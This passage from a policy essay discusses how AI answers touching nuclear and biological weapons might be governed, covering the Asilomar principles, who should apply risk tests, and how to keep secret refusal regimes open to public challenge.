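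Stolen physical-science secrets are harder to use than stolen cryptographic ones, because an enrichment method still requires uranium and a plant, while an attack on a cipher may require only computers. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when one body makes and enforces the decision. Enrichment roughly meets the first two conditions. A ban on AI answers would not meet the third, because several companies in at least two countries can build capable models.

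### Who should apply the tests?

In June 2026 the organisers of the Asilomar conference on nuclear and biological risks published seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). The principles require AI systems always to reinforce barriers against the use of nuclear and biological weapons, and never to erode them. They also state that developers should assess new capabilities before release and consider whether they make proliferation easier in practice. Finally, they call for all humanity to share the benefits of AI, and for any restrictions on dangerous capabilities to be accompanied by efforts to reduce governments' reasons for wanting those capabilities.

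A strict reading of the rule against eroding barriers would forbid any answer with even a slight military use, which would conflict with the aim of sharing the benefits. The principles don't include a way to choose between the two. The four tests provide one by treating the barrier around fissile material as much more important than small gains in general skill.

Companies have a commercial reason to rate the risk of their own questions as low. Herzog and colleagues note that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, but have often not restricted their valuable models. The researchers want a standing forum where developers and outside security experts can decide together which capabilities need closer scrutiny. Weapons specialists would have to take part, because a company's chemists may not recognise a nuclear hazard.

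Governments are already making some of these decisions privately. VandeHei reports that the US National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how officials and companies handled the cryptography findings.

Secrecy makes such decisions hard to challenge, and Bostrom warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. Sandberg recounts that Canada banned margarine for decades, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. A company that owned an enrichment process would benefit if an AI refused to help its competitors, and it could present its self-interest as concern about proliferation. The technical lists behind the tests have to stay secret, but the tests themselves, the fields they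 restrict and the number of questions refused can be made public.
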